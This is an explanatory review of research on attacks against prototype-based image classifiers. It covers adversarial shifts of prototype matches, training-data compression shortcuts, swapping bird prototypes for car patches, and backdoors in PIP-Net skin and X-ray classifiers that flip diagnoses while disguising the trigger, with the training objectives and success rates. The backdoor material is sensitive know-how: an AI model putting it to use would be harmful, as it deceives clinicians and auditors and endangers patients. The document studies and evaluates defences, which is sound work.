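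With the ResNet-18 encoder, the network classified 80.19% of test images correctly when the researchers had compressed them in the same pattern as the training images, but 44.75% when they had compressed none. The two test sets differ only in the images of 100 of the 200 species, so accuracy on those images must have fallen by about 71 percentage points. A ProtoPNet with the same encoder reached 75.75% on ordinary data, less than the 80.19% here. Evidently the networks used the compression artefacts to tell which half of the species a bird belonged to.

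None of this appears in the explanation. The user sees a head next to a similar head and assumes that the head's shape or color made the difference, when the compression mattered a great deal. This result worries me more than the moved head, because the explanation stays plausible and someone who supplies training data could cause the effect on purpose.

### Close in the network, different to the eye

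Hoffmann and colleagues attribute both results to a gap between how similar patches are inside the network and how similar they look in the image. Training makes the encoder place patches so that the network identifies species correctly. That objective doesn't require patches that look alike to be close together inside the network, or patches that look different to be far apart. Zheng and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion about their models.

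In one sense the explanations were faithful, because the altered stomach patch was close to the head prototype and the network did use that closeness.

Hoffmann and colleagues called for caution with prototype networks but did not conclude that they are useless. They urged particular caution in medical imaging, where people are worse at spotting an absurd match than in pictures of birds.

### Retraining with altered images

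One defense is adversarial training, in which the developer computes a harmful change to each training image and trains the network to classify the changed image correctly. Hoffmann and colleagues tried this with the same limit of 8 brightness levels and reran their attack on the retrained networks. The attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 34.0% with ResNet-18 and from 93.0% to 27.0% with ResNet-34. Accuracy on ordinary images also fell, from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34.

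The attack computed its gradients through the retrained networks, but it was otherwise the same 40-step attack as before, with no changes to get around adversarial training. The 34.0% and 27.0% are therefore lower bounds on what a white-box attacker could achieve.

The compression problem was much easier to fix. When the researchers compressed each training image with a probability of one half, regardless of species, the ResNet-18 network correctly classified 74.70% of the partly compressed test set and 76.32% of the original one, which reduced the gap from 35 points to less than 2. The scores of the top prototypes also became steadier, though not completely. But this method only works for image changes the developer has anticipated. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023), a review of how to evaluate these models, therefore recommends training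 with the image variations likely in the intended use and calls for research into stronger defences against deliberate attacks.

*PIP-Net* (2023) builds a similar idea into the training objective. It makes two randomly altered versions of each image and penalises the network when their patch vectors differ, using the loss −Σ log(z′·z″), where z′ and z″ are the vectors for corresponding patches. This gives similar vectors to patches that a person would call the same. The paper claims that this closes the gap between internal and visual similarity, because the prototypes correlate with real object parts, but its evidence covers only ordinary images. Baniecki and Biecek later planted backdoors in PIP-Net models for medical images.

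Zheng and colleagues had suggested limiting the encoder itself, which is more direct. Under a Lipschitz limit K, the encoder's output moves by at most K times as much as its input. Suppose a head patch is at distance 0.2 from the head prototype and a stomach patch is at 1.0. To make the stomach patch the closer match, an attacker has to close the gap of 0.8, so even if both vectors move, one must move by at least 0.4. If K times the largest permitted input change is below 0.4, the swap is impossible, whatever the attacker knows.

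*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) puts such a limit on the encoder of a prototype model for data like network traffic and suspicious PDF files. It reports an average accuracy of 97.33% and explanation stability of 100%. "Stability" here means that the same input gets the same explanation every time, so the figure doesn't measure whether the explanation stays the same when the input is slightly altered. A guarantee like the one in the example would also need a K small enough for the changes in question.

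### Does a prototype stay on the same part?

Adversarial training targets attacks, but a ProtoPNet's matches can shift from one body part to another even without an attack. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, measured this using a bird data set in which people had marked the positions of 15 body parts, such as the eye, breast and back. For each prototype and each test image of its species, they drew a fixed-size box around the best match and noted which parts fell inside.

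A prototype counts as consistent if the same part is inside the box in at least 80% of the images. The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes that pass. The stability score is the average percentage of images in which the box contains exactly the same parts before and after the researchers add noise to the pixels.

Across five encoders, the original ProtoPNet scored between 15.1% and 31.6% for consistency and between 53.8% and 60.4% for stability. Most of its prototypes did not stand for any particular part of a bird, though a few well-chosen examples in a paper can easily hide this.

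Huang and colleagues then changed the architecture in two ways. Later layers of an image network partly lose the information about where things are that early layers preserve, so they added a penalty for differences between the pattern of similarities among patches in a late layer and the pattern in an early one. They also stopped each species' prototypes from counting towards other species. In ProtoPNet, a prototype for a chipping sparrow's wing has to match that wing but not the almost identical wing of a field sparrow, which pushes the prototype towards odd features.

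With ResNet-34 as the encoder, the finished model scored 70.6% for consistency and 72.1% for stability, compared with 15.1% and 53.8% for ProtoPNet. Accuracy rose from 79.2% to 84.0%. Much of the improvement came from simpler changes, including a different similarity function, which alone raised consistency to 52.9% and stability to 66.3%. With VGG19 as the encoder, stability rose only from 60.4% to 63.5%.

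Those figures are for random noise. Huang and colleagues also tested noise optimised to disturb the prototypes' heat maps, and report that the results agreed with those for random noise. This is better than testing no attack, but the attack was not designed to defeat the two changes in particular.

Both scores have become standard. *Tell me why* (2025) adapted them to another data set with precise part labels, and *OPAL* (2026) still uses them, though it warns against generalising from the single bird data set on which it can compute them. Newer encoders have not solved the underlying problem. When *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) gave the original ProtoPNet a modern vision transformer as its encoder, the strongest matches in two example photographs were mostly in the background rather than on the bird.

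### Pixels outside the box

A prototype's match could appear on the head every time and still mislead if pixels elsewhere in the photograph produce it. The network computes each patch vector through many layers, each of which mixes in information from neighbouring patches, so the final vector for the head may depend on the background in the opposite corner. Carmichael, Jones and colleagues (2024) say in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that existing prototype networks locate their matches in the entire image, contrary to the explanations they display.

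Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, developed a test of whether the box shown to the user contains the reason for a match. They find the best-matching prototype, draw its box, and search for a change to the pixels outside the box that lowers the prototype's score. If the box contained the reason for the match, changing those pixels could not affect the score.

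For ProtoPNet it fell by 23.7% on average. The box's location also changed by an average of 24.0%, where 0% means the old and new boxes coincide and 100% means they do not overlap. Accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%, though the search had targeted only one prototype.

As a remedy, the researchers process each image twice during training, the second time with everything outside the box blanked out, and penalize the network if the prototype's heat map changes. They also cover random rectangles in half of the training images with noise or grey. With both measures, the score fell by only 1.7% under the same test and the location change was 8.5%. Accuracy was 76.5% before the attack, practically the same as without the remedy, and 74.0% after the attack. The second pass lengthened training by about 40%.

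The random rectangles may be the better choice. Alone, they reduced the drop in score to 5.0% and gave the best accuracy, 78.6% before the attack and 77.0% after. The penalty alone reduced the drop further, to 2.9%, but accuracy under attack was then 66.5%, slightly worse than with no remedy.

The effect also depended on architecture. TesNet, a prototype network that measures similarity by projecting patches onto prototypes instead of by distance, lost only 3.4% of its score without any remedy. Using an encoder whose patches take in less of the surrounding picture cut ProtoPNet's drop in score to 7.0% but somewhat reduced its accuracy. The remedy did little for ProtoPool, another variant, where the location change fell only from 31.8% to 30.0%.

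Sacha and colleagues recomputed the attack for each retrained network, with full access to that network, but they only tested changes outside the box. Hoffmann and colleagues' attack alters the patches where the prototype matches and where the attacker wants it to match. A network that depends only on pixels inside the box could still match a head prototype to an altered stomach.

None of the remedies here has been tested against an attacker trying to break it. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested whether prototype networks resist attacks because an attacker would also have to manipulate the explanation. On ballot images, attackers without access to the parameters reduced the accuracy of prototype networks as easily as that of ordinary networks. These attacks targeted only the prediction, so they tested neither the remedies nor how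 hard it is to change which part of an image a prototype matches without reading the parameters.

*Engram Memory Network* (2026) rightly measures how similar inputs look to their prototypes. It uses two automatic estimates of how similar images look to people, which the paper calls imperfect substitutes for human judgement, and reports an average improvement of 17.06% over the best earlier network. However, the comparison uses unattacked images.

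### When the picture and the vote disagree

Even if a match looks right, the user may misunderstand how it contributed to the answer. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a made-up network that uses five prototypes to tell emperor penguins from royal penguins. One photograph matches the prototypes with scores of 1, 3, 1, 8 and 2, where the 8 is for a royal penguin's beak. After weighting, the totals are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network answers royal. A display of only the best match would present the beak as the explanation.

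Another photograph scores 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2 on the five prototypes. The beak is still the best match, with the same score, so the display is the same. But the first two prototypes belong to the emperor penguin, and its total is now 137 against 115. The two photographs therefore get opposite answers with the same explanation, without any attack.

Soria and colleagues propose displaying enough matches to guarantee the prediction, meaning that any image satisfying the stated conditions would get the same label. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) extends the method to newer prototype networks. The method addresses omitted prototypes but not the moved head, because its conditions concern distances inside the network, the same distances that Hoffmann and colleagues changed.

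García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025), in *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, found a disagreement within a single prototype. Their networks, like PrototypeDL, store prototypes as vectors and use a decoder to turn them into pictures. They trained a four-layer network to separate handwritten zeros from all other digits, then copied its last four prototypes into a one-layer network. They kept those prototypes frozen while training the rest of the one-layer network, which reached 99.83% accuracy.

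One of the four prototypes decoded to a clear 0, but the last layer's weights, converted to percentages, assigned 66% of its contribution to "others". A user who saw only the decoded image would take the prototype as evidence for 0. The 12 test images closest to it were all zeros, and the network classified them all correctly, presumably because the remaining prototypes outweighed it.

The 66% shows only a modest preference, since 50% would mean none, and the conflict arose from training with frozen prototypes, without any change to an input. A related experiment on all ten digits is more troubling. García-Cuesta and colleagues froze prototypes made of random numbers, and the network still reached comparable accuracy and decoded them into sharp pictures. The decoder had learned to produce a recognisable picture from whatever vectors it was given, so a clear picture is weak evidence that the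 prototype represents what the picture shows. ProtoPNet avoids this particular problem by taking its prototypes from real training photographs, provided that the developer used the right ones.

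## A bird classifier that explains itself with pictures of cars

Whoever trains a prototype network decides which photographs it can show as explanations. Baniecki and Biecek carried out a training attack on finished networks that recognise 200 species of bird, replacing their prototypes with patches from photographs of cars. The best altered network still named the right species 85.7% of the time, compared with 87.2% before.

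### How a prototype gets its picture

For most of training, a prototype is a list of numbers with no picture attached. Chen and colleagues train ProtoPNet in three stages. In the first, they adjust the encoder and the prototypes together, pulling patches towards prototypes of their own species and pushing them away from the others. The resulting prototypes are good for telling species apart, but they need not match a patch of any real photograph.

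The second stage, projection, fixes this. The training program encodes every training image of a species and replaces each of that species' prototypes p with the nearest patch vector it finds:

p ← the z that minimises ‖z − p‖

Here z runs over every patch of those images. The prototype is now identical to the vector of a real patch, and the network can display that patch. In the third stage, Chen and colleagues freeze everything except the last layer and retune its weights, penalizing those that connect a prototype to a species other than its own.

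Projection usually reduces accuracy only slightly. Chen and colleagues proved that, roughly speaking, a correct prediction stays correct after projection if two conditions hold. First, each prototype must move only a short way relative to its distance from the image's best-matching patch (less than about 41% of that distance, for prototypes of the right species). Second, the right species must lead the runner-up by a wide margin, at least about 14 points with ten prototypes per species. Neither condition depends on what the replacement patch depicts, so a patch of a car would do just as well if its vector were close enough.

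Baniecki and Biecek tested this on ProtoViT, a newer design that Ma, Donnelly, Rudin, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024). Its encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and uses attention to compute a vector for each. A prototype consists of up to four smaller vectors, which the network matches with patches that lie near one another in the new image. Each matched pair has a cosine similarity between −1 and 1, so the total for a prototype lies between −4 and 4. As in ProtoPNet, each species has ten prototypes.

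ProtoViT was a strong target. When Ma and colleagues ran Sacha and colleagues' test on it, changing pixels outside the box, the prototype's score fell by only 2.9%, far less than ProtoPNet's, though the box still moved by 21.7%. They also regarded projection as essential, arguing that without it or something similar, prototypes are arbitrary vectors with no clear meaning and do not make a network more interpretable.

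### Projecting onto the wrong photographs

The attack repeats the projection with images the attacker chooses. Baniecki and Biecek start with a trained ProtoViT and run every foreign image through its encoder. For each image, they record how similar it is to each prototype and which of its patches produced the match. Then, for each prototype in turn, they find the foreign image with the highest score and replace the prototype's vectors with those of the image's matching patches. Finally, they retune the last layer to make up for the difference between the old and new vectors.

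They compared the attack with the simpler method of training a ProtoViT normally but giving it the foreign images at the projection stage. ProtoViT projects each prototype only onto images of its own species, and cars have none, so they assigned the cars to species at random. That leaves about 41 of the 8,144 car photographs for each species. In the attack, each prototype can be projected onto any of the 8,144, which is probably why the attack does better.

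The researchers used two sets of foreign images: the cars, and 2,044 photographs of birds from 13 classes, such as hens, vultures and king penguins, that they had not found among the 200 species. They used three encoders and ran each experiment five times. The table shows average accuracy on the ordinary bird test set.

| Encoder | Own prototypes | Unfamiliar birds: simple method / attack | Cars: simple method / attack |
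|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.6% / 79.7% | 68.6% / 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.7% / 84.2% | 77.1% / 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 82.7% / 85.6% | 74.5% / 85.7% |

With the CaiT encoder, replacing the prototypes with cars lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, or about 87 of the 5,794 test photographs, which was no worse than replacing them with unfamiliar birds. Ma and colleagues had reported 85.8% for an unaltered ProtoViT with this encoder, so a buyer who compared the altered network with the published figure would find nothing wrong. DeiT-Tiny, the smallest encoder, was harder to manipulate and lost 6.7 points with cars. The simple method lost an average of 12.5 points with cars, and Baniecki and Biecek suggest that such large losses may be why nobody had noticed the problem before. They also found that accuracy falls as they replace more of the prototypes, so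 an attacker who needs only a few misleading pictures would lose less accuracy.

A network can recognise birds by comparing them with cars probably in part because its last layer receives 2,000 similarity scores at once. Even if no single score means much, together they give a lot of information about where an image lies in the encoder's space, much as distances to enough landmarks fix a position on a map. García-Cuesta and colleagues' results suggest the same, since their networks classified digits using frozen random prototypes. But the car patches can't be entirely arbitrary here, because the attack worked better than the simple method, and it evidently helps to pick patches whose vectors are close to the original prototypes. Baniecki and Biecek note the need to separate the effect of this similarity from that of the retuned weights.

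### Headlights and hens

In one example, a DeiT-Small network with car prototypes correctly identifies a Least Auklet, a small seabird. The top reason it displays is that the bird's eye resembles a car's headlight. The similarity score is 3.23 out of 4, or an average cosine of about 0.81 per pair of vectors.

The match looks absurd but has a sort of logic, since both things are round and shiny. One could say similarly that another prototype responds to black wings on birds and black doors on cars, and that a third responds to orange on either. The network also seems to recognise the Lazuli Bunting, a blue bird, by its resemblance to blue car parts. Baniecki and Biecek warn against taking such stories as an account of what the network has learned. People who expect two patches to match will look for a likeness and usually find one. They do this with genuine bird prototypes too, but the habit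 is easier to notice with cars.

The cars would not deceive anyone for long. The explanation is implausible, but it is accurate in a narrow sense, because the altered network does compare the eye with the headlight and does use the score. The experiment shows that good accuracy is no evidence that the prototypes are meaningful. A developer who sees 85.7% accuracy on the test set cannot conclude that the network has learned to look for typical beaks and wing bars.

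Unlike the cars, the unfamiliar birds could deceive a user. Someone who sees a few square centimetres of brown feathers next to a similar patch of the new bird has no obvious way to tell that the feathers belong to a hen. The network again uses the comparison in its computation, but the user wrongly takes the picture to show a typical piece of the species that the network has named. The risk is greater where the user can't easily recognise a picture that doesn't belong. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) lists uses of prototype networks in chest x-rays, breast cancer and MRI scans for Alzheimer's disease. A patch of tissue from the wrong disease would be much harder to spot than a headlight.

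This part of the evidence has two weaknesses. Baniecki and Biecek say that the swap might be hard to discover when a user sees only small patches, but they judged this from examples and did not test it with users. The unfamiliar birds may also be more similar to the original 200 species than intended. One of the 13 classes is "jay", and the 200 species include the Florida jay, so a few prototypes may come from close relatives of the birds they are supposed to represent. The cars don't have this problem, and they did about as well as the unfamiliar birds with the two larger encoders, so any such similarity probably makes little difference to the accuracy figures.

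An auditor with the parameters and the training photographs should be able to detect either version. In a network that hasn't been tampered with, each prototype is identical to the vector of some training patch of its species, so the auditor can encode the training set and look for an exact match for each prototype. The hen's vector would not have one. Encoding the displayed picture and comparing it with the stored prototype would not be enough, because the hen patch does produce the stored vector. A developer who expected the auditor to search the training set could defeat the check by adding the hens to the training photographs under the wrong species.

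### "At most explainable"

Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". They accept that the pictures can help people question a model after training, as post-hoc explanations can. But they think the networks offer no higher guarantee of correctness than a black box, and that calling them "interpretable" may do harm by giving users a false sense of security.

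They have other reasons for this besides the swap. Many prototypes are nearly redundant, and the last layer can give such prototypes interchangeable or even contradictory weights. A prototype can also have a high similarity score and a low weight, or the reverse, and it is unclear whether a user should pay attention to the score or the weight.

The designers of ProtoPNet and ProtoViT do not appear to have published a reply, but their earlier work suggests one. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, which Rudin and Chen wrote with colleagues in 2021, defines an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints chosen to make it easier for people to understand. Projection onto patches of the right species is such a constraint, and the attack removes it. A defender could therefore say that Baniecki and Biecek only showed that the network stops being interpretable when the constraint that made it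 interpretable is removed. That is a good answer for a hospital that trained its own network and knows where the pictures came from, but it is much less useful to one that bought its network, because accuracy is nearly the same whether or not the developer respected the constraint.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* also argues that interpretable models do not have to create trust, but let users decide whether to trust them. On this view, the car prototypes are a success for the design, because a user who sees a headlight offered as evidence for a seabird will reject the network. An ordinary image classifier could have an equally strange basis for its answers and give no warning. However, users would not get the same warning from the hen.

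The car pictures most weaken the defence of the encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into features. *Interpretable Machine Learning* concedes that people may not be able to follow this step, but says they may be able to verify visually that the network has extracted a particular feature. Suppose a user sees an eye matched with an eye and concludes that the network has found an eye. If the network does nearly as well after someone replaces the second eye with a headlight, the picture of the eye was a poor guide to what the prototype responds to. A defender can still reply that retuning the last layer turned it into a different network, and the accuracy figures alone can't settle how much of the accuracy came from the retuning.

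This experiment can't support the verdict as a claim about every honestly trained prototype network, because the swap covers one architecture and one set of birds. Baniecki and Biecek left other pairs of data sets to future work. Wider tests are difficult partly because researchers have mostly used the same birds and cars, and have trained no prototype networks on ImageNet, the much larger collection normally used to test image classifiers. The verdict is much better supported as a claim about what the architecture guarantees. Baniecki and Biecek compare prototype networks with linear models and decision trees, which are readable if they are small and unreadable if they have thousands of coefficients or branches. Prototype networks likewise have to be judged one model at a time.

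Later papers have mostly kept the old description. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) still presents prototype networks as reasoning transparently from cases, in contrast to unfaithful post-hoc methods. But it addresses a fault related to the redundancy that Baniecki and Biecek describe. Prototypes tend to collapse onto the single most useful region of the object, so several supposedly different reasons are really the same reason.

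Mathematical guarantees do not protect against the swap either, although Soria and colleagues state that misleading explanations are impossible with their method. Their guarantee, which *Beyond $L_2$* extends to networks that use cosine similarity, would still hold with car prototypes. The user would get a list of headlights and doors that is provably enough to produce the answer "Least Auklet".

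### Networks without a projection stage

The substitution only works on a model that stores prototypes as vectors and ties them to pictures by projection, and several designs don't do this. ProtoPFormer, another prototype network with a transformer encoder, skips projection because its designers found that it reduced accuracy. ProtoConcepts illustrates each prototype with all the training patches within a certain distance of it. PIP-Net has no projection, and Baniecki and Biecek acknowledge that this makes it safe from their substitution. Concept bottleneck models have no prototypes, and Baniecki and Biecek recommend them for secure uses, though they knew of no work that had tested such models against backdoors.

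Ma and colleagues criticise ProtoPFormer for leaving out projection, because the training patch nearest to an unprojected prototype may be arbitrarily far away. If it is, the picture beside the prototype shows something that the network never compares with anything. This objection does not apply to ProtoConcepts, because its distance limit determines which patches count.

PIP-Net's pictures are also only illustrations. After training, the developer searches a set of images for the patches that activate each prototype most strongly and displays those. Searching a different set would produce different pictures without changing the model's parameters or accuracy. Baniecki and Biecek didn't test this on PIP-Net, but they attacked it with a backdoor that changes the diagnosis and keeps the trigger out of the explanation.

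## Medical image classifiers that hide the trigger behind a diagnosis

A skin-cancer classifier with a backdoor can label a malignant lesion benign whenever the photograph has a small pattern in one corner, and still show patches of ordinary skin as the explanation. Baniecki and Biecek built such classifiers from PIP-Net. They also replaced bird prototypes with cars, which made the explanations absurd but left most predictions correct. The backdoor is far more dangerous for a patient because the explanation looks normal when the prediction is wrong.

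The attacker must control the training, and someone has to add the pattern to an image later. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, point out that companies commonly pay outside platforms to train their models, and that an intruder could replace a finished model with an altered one.

### A scoring sheet of prototypes

PIP-Net uses an image network to divide the picture into a grid of patches, 26 by 26 in the original version with the ConvNeXt encoder. The network gives each patch one number per prototype, with the numbers for each patch adding up to 1, and doesn't store the prototypes as vectors. A number close to 1 means that the patch belongs almost entirely to that prototype. Each prototype's presence score is its highest number anywhere in the grid. To score a class, PIP-Net multiplies the presence scores by that class's weights and adds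 up the results. No weight is negative, so a prototype can raise a class's score but never lower it, and most weights are zero.

Suppose PIP-Net gives a ragged dark edge in a photograph of a malignant lesion a presence score of 0.9, and an even brown area a score of 0.8 (the numbers are invented). If the edge has a weight of 5 for "malignant" and the brown area has a weight of 2 for "benign", the totals are 4.5 for "malignant" and 1.6 for "benign", so PIP-Net classifies the lesion as malignant. The user sees a box around each patch, along with similar patches from other images.

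This display can expose a real fault. Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, trained a PIP-Net on skin photographs in which half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones had a coloured calibration patch next to them. They found 43 prototypes that responded to the patches. Pasting a patch into malignant test images reduced the model's accuracy on malignant lesions from 67% to 9.1%. Setting the weights of those prototypes to zero, without retraining, raised accuracy on the same images to 65.7%.

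The coloured patch acted as a trigger, though nobody had planted it. The prototypes revealed it, which is probably the best evidence for PIP-Net's design. Accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem, because the model correctly classified every benign image with a coloured patch. Baniecki and Biecek wanted to know if someone could plant a trigger that the prototypes would not reveal.

### Disguise and red herring

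Noppel and colleagues had already hidden backdoors from post-hoc explanations, and Baniecki and Biecek borrowed two of their attacks. In a disguising attack, the trigger changes the prediction but not the explanation. In a red-herring attack, the trigger also makes the explanation point to false evidence for the new prediction.

Noppel and colleagues trained their models to minimise

(1 − λ) × (prediction error) + λ × (distance from the target explanation)

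A disguise aims to reproduce the explanation that the unaltered model would have given, while a red herring aims to show whatever the attacker wants the user to see. Noppel and colleagues noted that a disguise makes little sense for software that detects malware, because an analyst would see an app labelled harmless with its malicious features highlighted. They considered disguises more useful for images, and also used them to defeat tools that look for backdoors by checking explanations. But a doctor might also be suspicious if the label "benign" came with a box around a ragged dark edge.

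An attacker can't flip PIP-Net's label without changing at least one of the presence scores in its explanation, because PIP-Net computes the label from those scores. With a post-hoc method, an attacker can in principle flip the label and leave the explanation unchanged. PIP-Net's built-in explanation is therefore an advantage, but a small one, because changing one score can be enough to flip the label. In the invented example, a single new patch with a presence of 1.0 and a weight of 4 for "benign" would raise the benign total from 1.6 to 5.6, above the 4.5 for "malignant".

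PIP-Net is also harder to attack because it displays evidence for both classes. Even if the evidence for "benign" looked right, the evidence for "malignant" could still point to the trigger and show why the model hadn't chosen that class. Baniecki and Biecek therefore controlled the explanations for all classes, whereas Noppel and colleagues had controlled only the one for the predicted class.

### Training the backdoor

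Baniecki and Biecek start with a trained PIP-Net and keep an unaltered copy for reference. For each training image, they make a second version with the trigger added and the label reversed. Then they continue training, minimising

0.5C + aA₁ + bA₂ + uU₁ + vU₂

C is the prediction error on both versions of the image. Minimizing it trains the model to stay accurate on clean images and to give the opposite label when the trigger is present.

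The two A terms keep the altered model's explanations close to those of the reference copy. A₁ compares the altered model's patch numbers for the clean image with the reference copy's numbers for the same image. A₂ compares the altered model's numbers for the image with the trigger with the reference copy's numbers for the clean one. Both use PIP-Net's own formula for comparing patches, −log(z·ẑ), where z and ẑ are the two rows of numbers for a patch. With only two prototypes, the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) give a penalty of 0.20, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) give 1.71.

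The U terms, which also come from PIP-Net's normal training, penalise the model if some prototypes never appear in a batch of images. U₁ applies to clean images and U₂ to images with the trigger.

Baniecki and Biecek set a = 2 and b = 4 for the disguising attack, so changes to a triggered image's explanation are heavily penalized. For the red herring, they set a = 1 and b = 0, so the explanation is free to change. They also changed u and v slightly, but the change in b distinguishes the two attacks.

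A disguise works even when b is this high, probably because PIP-Net averages the A penalty over the whole grid but takes the presence score from a single patch. If one of the grid's 676 patches switches to a benign prototype, the average penalty hardly rises, but the patch's points count in full. That patch doesn't have to contain the trigger, because pixels outside the displayed box can also change a prototype's score, as in Sacha and colleagues' test.

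In the red herring attack, the false evidence is a by-product of training the model to reverse its answer. The objective has no term for making that evidence convincing or for hiding the trigger. Noppel and colleagues, by contrast, chose a target explanation. Baniecki and Biecek suggest that the model matches some other prototype because none exists for the trigger, but this is an intuition they did not test.

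### How often the diagnosis changed

The experiments used two medical image datasets. ISIC 2019 contains skin photographs, with 25,331 for training and 8,238 for testing. Baniecki and Biecek treated ordinary moles as benign and everything else as malignant, including test images of unknown type, so "malignant" is a broader category here than in a clinic. MURA contains bone X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, with 36,808 for training and 3,197 for testing.

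The attack used four different small patches as triggers and placed one at random in any of the four corners. This is harder than the usual test with one trigger in one place. The researchers tried three encoders and ran each experiment three times. In the table, "success" is the percentage of triggered images whose prediction changed, and "accuracy" is measured on clean images before and after the attack.

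| Images and encoder | Disguising: accuracy | Disguising: success | Red herring: accuracy | Red herring: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet-18 | 86.3% → 84.3% | 87.8% | 86.3% → 85.8% | 89.1% |
| Skin, ResNet-50 | 87.3% → 82.5% | 81.6% | 87.0% → 85.8% | 90.5% |
| Skin, ConvNeXt-T | 87.6% → 87.5% | 91.0% | 87.6% → 87.6% | 97.3% |
| Bone, ResNet-18 | 81.2% → 76.7% | 77.1% | 81.2% → 74.8% | 77.9% |
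| Bone, ResNet-50 | 82.2% → 76.9% | 74.6% | 82.2% → 79.5% | 84.5% |
| Bone, ConvNeXt-T | 82.6% → 80.2% | 83.6% | 82.6% → 82.2% | 95.8% |

ConvNeXt-T, the newest of the three encoders, was the easiest to attack. On skin photographs, the disguising attack lowered its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, or about 8 of the 8,238 test images. On bone X-rays, the red-herring model reached 82.2% accuracy, close to the 82.1% that Nauta and colleagues reported for an unattacked PIP-Net with this encoder.

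The disguising attack on ResNet-50 with bone X-rays was much weaker. A quarter of the triggered images kept their original prediction, and accuracy on clean images dropped by 5.3 points, or about 170 X-rays. Baniecki and Biecek attribute this to two difficulties in training: even unmanipulated models are harder to train on MURA, and ResNets are harder to train than ConvNeXt. They chose the weights in the objective by hand and expect tuning to improve the results, so a determined attacker could probably do better than the table shows.

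The red herring succeeded more often than the disguise in all six rows. This makes sense because a model whose explanation can change freely has more ways to change its answer.

### How well the trigger was hidden

The success rate measures how often the prediction changed, regardless of what the explanation shows. A rate of 97.3% therefore doesn't mean that the explanation hid the trigger in 97.3% of the images. Baniecki and Biecek don't report how often it did.

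The researchers did measure how far the explanations moved, using the same penalty as in training. On average, this penalty was 1.3 times as high for triggered images as for clean ones in the disguising attack, and 26 times as high in the red herring attack. For ConvNeXt-T on skin photographs, it rose from 6.55 to 7.81 with the disguise and from 11.0 to 430 with the red herring. The training evidently worked as intended. But the average can be small even if one box is right on the trigger, so these numbers can't establish that the trigger was hidden.

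The direct evidence is a set of example images. In one, the trigger changes the model's prediction for an X-ray from abnormal to normal, and in each case a single patch away from the trigger supplies most of the points. In a disguising example, one new, plausible-looking prototype changes the prediction. In a red-herring example, the model displays more convincing evidence for the false prediction. Baniecki and Biecek also show heat maps, which are more faithful than boxes because a box only roughly outlines the area that matched.

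The attack sometimes failed. Some predictions did not change, and some explanations highlighted the trigger as an important reason. According to Baniecki and Biecek, the attack failed only for a particular corner or for one particular trigger of the four. An attacker could avoid those, but would have to test the backdoor before using it. No doctors took part in the study, so it is unknown how often the false evidence would convince one.

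### Looking through all the prototypes

*PIP-Net* presents the full set of prototypes as showing the model's entire reasoning. An auditor could therefore inspect every prototype instead of individual predictions, much as Nauta and colleagues found the 43 prototypes that responded to coloured patches. Baniecki and Biecek did this with a backdoored skin classifier. They displayed the ten closest image patches for each of its 70 prototypes, but the patches did not reveal the backdoor.

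None of the images that supplied the patches contained a trigger. Nauta and colleagues could find the coloured patches because half of the benign photographs had them, but a planted trigger appears only in the attacker's altered copies, which the attacker has no reason to share.

Even with the altered copies, the auditor might not recognise the trigger. If the attack has worked, the prototypes that respond to a triggered image respond to the skin or bone in it, and the closest patches would again show skin or bone. The auditor would do better to look for prototypes of the benign class that respond strongly to malignant lesions, but a model that hasn't been attacked and is 87% accurate has some too.

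Covering each corner of an image in turn would expose the triggers in this experiment, since the diagnosis would change back when the trigger was covered. This check would not work for a trigger without a location. Baniecki and Biecek suggest studying such triggers in future research, including changes in rotation, sharpness and colour temperature, any of which could pass for a normal difference between two cameras.

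### "I haven't seen this before"

PIP-Net's ability to decline to answer might also seem to help. If an image contains none of the relevant prototypes, every class should score near zero and the model should decline. *PIP-Net* describes this as the ability to say "I haven't seen this before" and tests it with photographs of pets, birds and cars. The test sets a minimum score for each class so that the model accepts 95% of familiar images, then counts how many unfamiliar ones also pass. A model trained on 37 breeds of cat and dog accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs. A model trained on birds accepted 1.1% of car photographs and 8.1% of pet photographs.

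Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce this with their medical models. On average, the models accepted about 65% of bird photographs as skin lesions or bone X-rays, even with thresholds more favourable than the original 95%. They never declined to answer when given an unfamiliar image.

The original models had between 37 and 200 classes and the medical ones had two, which could affect the results. Baniecki and Biecek also don't report repeating the test on pets and cars. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the original figures, but it is a good reason not to rely on abstention in a hospital.

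PIP-Net's design may explain part of the failure. Each patch's prototype scores add up to 1 whatever the patch depicts, so a patch of feathers has to count towards some prototype. The model can decline to classify the image only if the feathers are assigned to prototypes that have no weight for any class, and nothing guarantees this for images unlike any in training.

Nauta and colleagues got a medical PIP-Net to abstain, but only after changing it by hand. They found that 20 of the 42 prototypes for hip fracture responded only to a type of X-ray that the hospital takes in the emergency room when a patient can't move. Such patients often have a broken hip, so the model could recognise the type of X-ray instead of the fracture. After the researchers disabled those prototypes, the model gave roughly half of the X-rays of this type a score of zero for both classes.

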